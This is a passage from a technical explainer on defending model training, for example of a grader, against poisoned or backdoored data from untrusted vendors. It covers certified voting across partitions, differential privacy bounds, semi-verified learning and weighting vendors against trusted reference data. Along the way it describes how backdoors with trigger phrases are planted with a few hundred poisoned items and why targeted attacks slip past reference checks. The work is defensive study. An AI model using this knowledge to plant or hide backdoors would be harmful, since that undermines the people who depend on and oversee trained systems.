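The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The theoretical maximum was 250. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with about that many documents.

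Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Adapting only each model's last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163. The delay disappears if the buyer has the hardware to run all the models at once. All 500 also start from the same pre-trained model, and the certificate doesn't cover poison in that model's own training data.

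Longer text is harder to certify, because a change to one word can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker also trained 20 models on separate parts of a dataset of human preferences between replies. With one poisoned example allowed, plain voting could guarantee only about the first six tokens of a reply on average, and with nine allowed, fewer than one. A run-off between the two leading tokens, again with nine poisoned examples allowed, certified the first token of 42% to 62% of replies, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 46% for plain voting.

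A buyer may not care whether the wording changes, as long as the model doesn't produce something harmful. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify that an attacker can't induce a particular harmful continuation. When the attacker had to use the same nine poisoned examples against a whole batch of 100 prompts, the method could rule out the harmful first token for more than 92% of prompts with each of the three models.

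Voting may also help against attacks that are too large for any certificate to cover. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model but at most 5.7% against the 20 voting models.

### Limiting influence with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of randomised training methods that limits how much a model reveals about any one contributor. It also limits how much any one contributor can change the model, which is what a buyer worried about poisoned data wants.

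The definition applies to a chosen unit of data, which could be an item, an annotator or a vendor. If an attacker replaces any one unit, the probability of any outcome can grow by a factor of at most e^λ, plus a small allowance δ. (Papers write ε for λ, but ε already means the fraction of bad vendors here.) A common way to achieve this is to cap each unit's contribution at every training step and then add random noise.

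Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned this property into certificates. In federated learning, many users train one model together without handing over their data. The argument is short if δ is negligible. Let A be the model's average confidence in its preferred answer over many training runs, and B its confidence in the runner-up. With k poisoned units, A can't fall below A × e^(−kλ), and B can't rise above B × e^(kλ). The preferred answer therefore stays ahead as long as

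k < ln(A/B) / (2λ).

Suppose the grader's average confidence is 0.9 for a fail and 0.1 for a pass. If λ is 0.1 and each item is a unit, the certificate covers ten poisoned items, whether they come from one vendor or ten. Covering 250 poisoned items would require λ below 0.0044, which means adding a great deal of noise. If each vendor is a unit instead and λ is 0.5, the certificate covers two vendors, even if all their items are poisoned.

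The choice of unit has the same consequences as it does for partitions. The majority limit also applies to the formula, at least on questions where the two marks are interchangeable. If reversing every grade in the data would swap the two confidences, then A/B can't exceed e^(20λ), because the reversal changes all 20 vendors. The formula then gives k < 10, so it can certify a result against at most nine bad vendors.

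Privacy also limits targeted attacks directly. Suppose graders trained on clean data would pass a triggered bad answer in 2% of training runs. With λ at 0.1, ten poisoned items can raise this to at most 5.4%. With 250 poisoned items, the limit is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

According to Xie and colleagues, more privacy always strengthens this kind of limit on the attacker's success, but it doesn't always help certify individual predictions, because the added noise makes the model less confident and moves A and B closer together. They found that moderately strong privacy worked best. The model also tolerated fewer bad users when honest users differed more from one another. For the buyer, hiding one vendor among 20 takes much more noise than hiding one item among 200,000, so vendor-level privacy would probably reduce accuracy a lot.

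Later work extends these certificates to attackers who also alter the inputs. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the privacy guarantees of training and prediction in one calculation, which it also applies to partition voting. If there are 250 poisoned items and 1,000 graders, a grader picked at random has at most a 25% chance of having received a poisoned item. Suppose the grader also adds noise to each answer it reads, so that a small change to the answer can shift the probability of any mark by at most 10 percentage points. The two attacks together can then shift that probability by at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, so a mark that leads by more than twice that, or 65 percentage points, is safe from both.

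The paper tests its methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are much simpler than language tasks. Certifying privately trained models also requires training many of them to estimate the average confidence. The guarantees depend on careful accounting, and the paper reports that an earlier analysis did not account for how several poisoned examples can add up in one training step.

### Using a few trusted items when most data is bad

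Voting methods and differential privacy limit the effect of a small amount of poisoned data. If most of the data may be bad, the buyer needs evidence from outside that data.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study a learner that has a small set of verified items and a large dataset of which only a known fraction, possibly well under half, is honest. They call this semi-verified learning. Bad data that closely resembles the good data can bias the result only a little, while bad data that looks very different forms a separate group. The learner therefore produces a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is roughly right, and uses the verified items to choose one. Choosing among M answers takes on the order of log M verified items.

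The rounding-slip example shows why so few verified answers are enough. If 12 vendors fail every answer that contains a slip and the other eight pass them all, one correctly graded slip shows which group is right. If 10% of answers contain a slip, a random set of 50 verified answers has about a 0.5% chance of containing none.

The guarantees for harder problems are rougher. Suppose each item consists of several measurements and the buyer wants the average of each. If σ bounds the spread of honest items in every direction, Charikar and colleagues' method has an error of order σ divided by the square root of the honest fraction, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10% honest data, that is about 3.2σ. This is useless for a single pass rate, where σ is at most 0.5. But with 1,000 measurements per item, the average of 50 verified items alone would be off by about 4.5σ, so even data that is 90%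 bad helps.

More data doesn't reduce this error. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that earlier methods put only rough answers on the list, so even the best one is rough.

*A Data Prism* applies the semi-verified idea to individual evaluators. If more than one evaluator in 16 is always right, four randomly chosen items per evaluator are enough to recover almost all the correct answers. If the good evaluators also make independent mistakes 40% of the time, the paper's formula gives 16 items each, still far fewer than the 100 that the buyer's annotators handle. The annotators' assignments would have to overlap, so the buyer would pay for many grades of the same answer. An annotator who grades honestly except when a trigger phrase appears doesn't count as good, because the mistakes aren't random.

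The buyer could also ignore its vendors and train only on trusted items. Chaudhuri and colleagues' formula suggests when this is worthwhile for estimating a simple average. The error from k trusted items is of order 1/√k, and the error from plentiful data with a fraction t of it bad is of order t. Trusted items alone are better only if there are more than about 1/t² of them, which is 100 items if 10% of the vendors' data is bad and 2,500 if 2% is.

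### Checking each vendor against trusted data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, use a trusted reference set to decide how much weight each source deserves. Their method computes the discrepancy d_i, the measure used in Konstantinov and colleagues' filter, between each source i and the reference set. It then chooses weights w_i that add up to one and make the following as small as possible:

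Σ w_i d_i + c √(Σ w_i²/m_i).

The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set, and the second favours spreading the weight over many items. The learner sets c by testing on the reference set, then trains on all the sources with these weights. Because the method compares each source with the reference set instead of with other sources, it doesn't need to assume a limit on the number of bad sources.

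They tested it on 37,322 photographs of animals. In each run, they divided 30,000 photographs into 60 groups of 500, kept one group as the reference set and treated the other 59 as sources. The task was to predict one of 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black. They corrupted some sources in one of six ways, including changing every label to "yes", shuffling the labels and blurring the images. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

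Further tests altered only 50% or 20% of the items in each corrupted source, and are among the few direct tests of partial corruption. The next table shows how often the method did significantly better than pooling all the data. Each cell covers 510 comparisons, one for each combination of attribute and type of corruption.

| Corrupted sources, out of 59 | All items altered | 50% altered | 20% altered |
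|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 267 | 82 | 0 |
| 30 | 370 | 158 | 0 |
| 40 | 438 | 215 | 0 |
| 50 | 468 | 241 | 1 |
| 55 | 479 | 223 | 2 |
| 59 | 484 | 168 | 1 |

The method was never significantly worse than pooling. It worked well with a corrupted majority when the corrupted sources contained only bad items, but its advantage shrank when half of their items were good and almost vanished when 80% were.

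The results depended heavily on the type of corruption. With half of the items altered, the method never significantly beat pooling when images were blurred, however many sources were affected. When labels were changed to "yes" in all 59 sources, it beat pooling on 84 of the 85 attributes. But in that case it never significantly beat training on the reference set alone, so it had probably learned to give the sources very little weight.

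The results at 20% don't necessarily mean the method failed. Even with all 59 sources corrupted, it significantly beat the reference set alone in 404 of the 510 comparisons, so data with 20% of its items altered was usually still worth using. Pooling may have coped with these alterations, which weren't designed to exploit it. The researchers also counted a difference as significant only when it exceeded the sum of the two methods' standard deviations, which is a demanding test.

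But the method would have struggled to detect 20% corruption anyway. Altering a fifth of a source's items changes any predictor's error rate on that source by at most 0.2. The predictors in this experiment used 100 features, and with only 500 images in each group, some predictor will do noticeably better on one honest group than on another by chance. When sources have 500 items each, comparing them on a single frequency becomes worthwhile at about 4.5% bad items, but choosing among many predictors raises that threshold.

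The buyer has the same difficulty if its reference set is small. With 1,000 candidate graders and 500 trusted items, chance can shift some candidate's measured error rate by about 0.10. Vendor 7's 250 poisoned items can shift an error rate by only 0.025. Larger deliveries don't help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the reference set.

A larger trusted reference set would reveal smaller differences in average error, but it might still miss a backdoor. If the trigger phrase never appears in the set, graders with and without the backdoor can give identical marks on every item. Trusted data helps against a majority of bad vendors because large, widespread errors show up in ordinary examples, but a targeted attack is designed to leave those examples unaffected.

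The reference set has to be correct as well as free of tampering. If the buyer's own staff work from the same ambiguous instructions as the vendors, their grades will contain the same mistakes, and the method will give the most weight to vendors that share them. People who know what the instructions were meant to achieve should therefore grade the reference items, and the buyer should keep those items off the platforms and chatbots that its vendors use.
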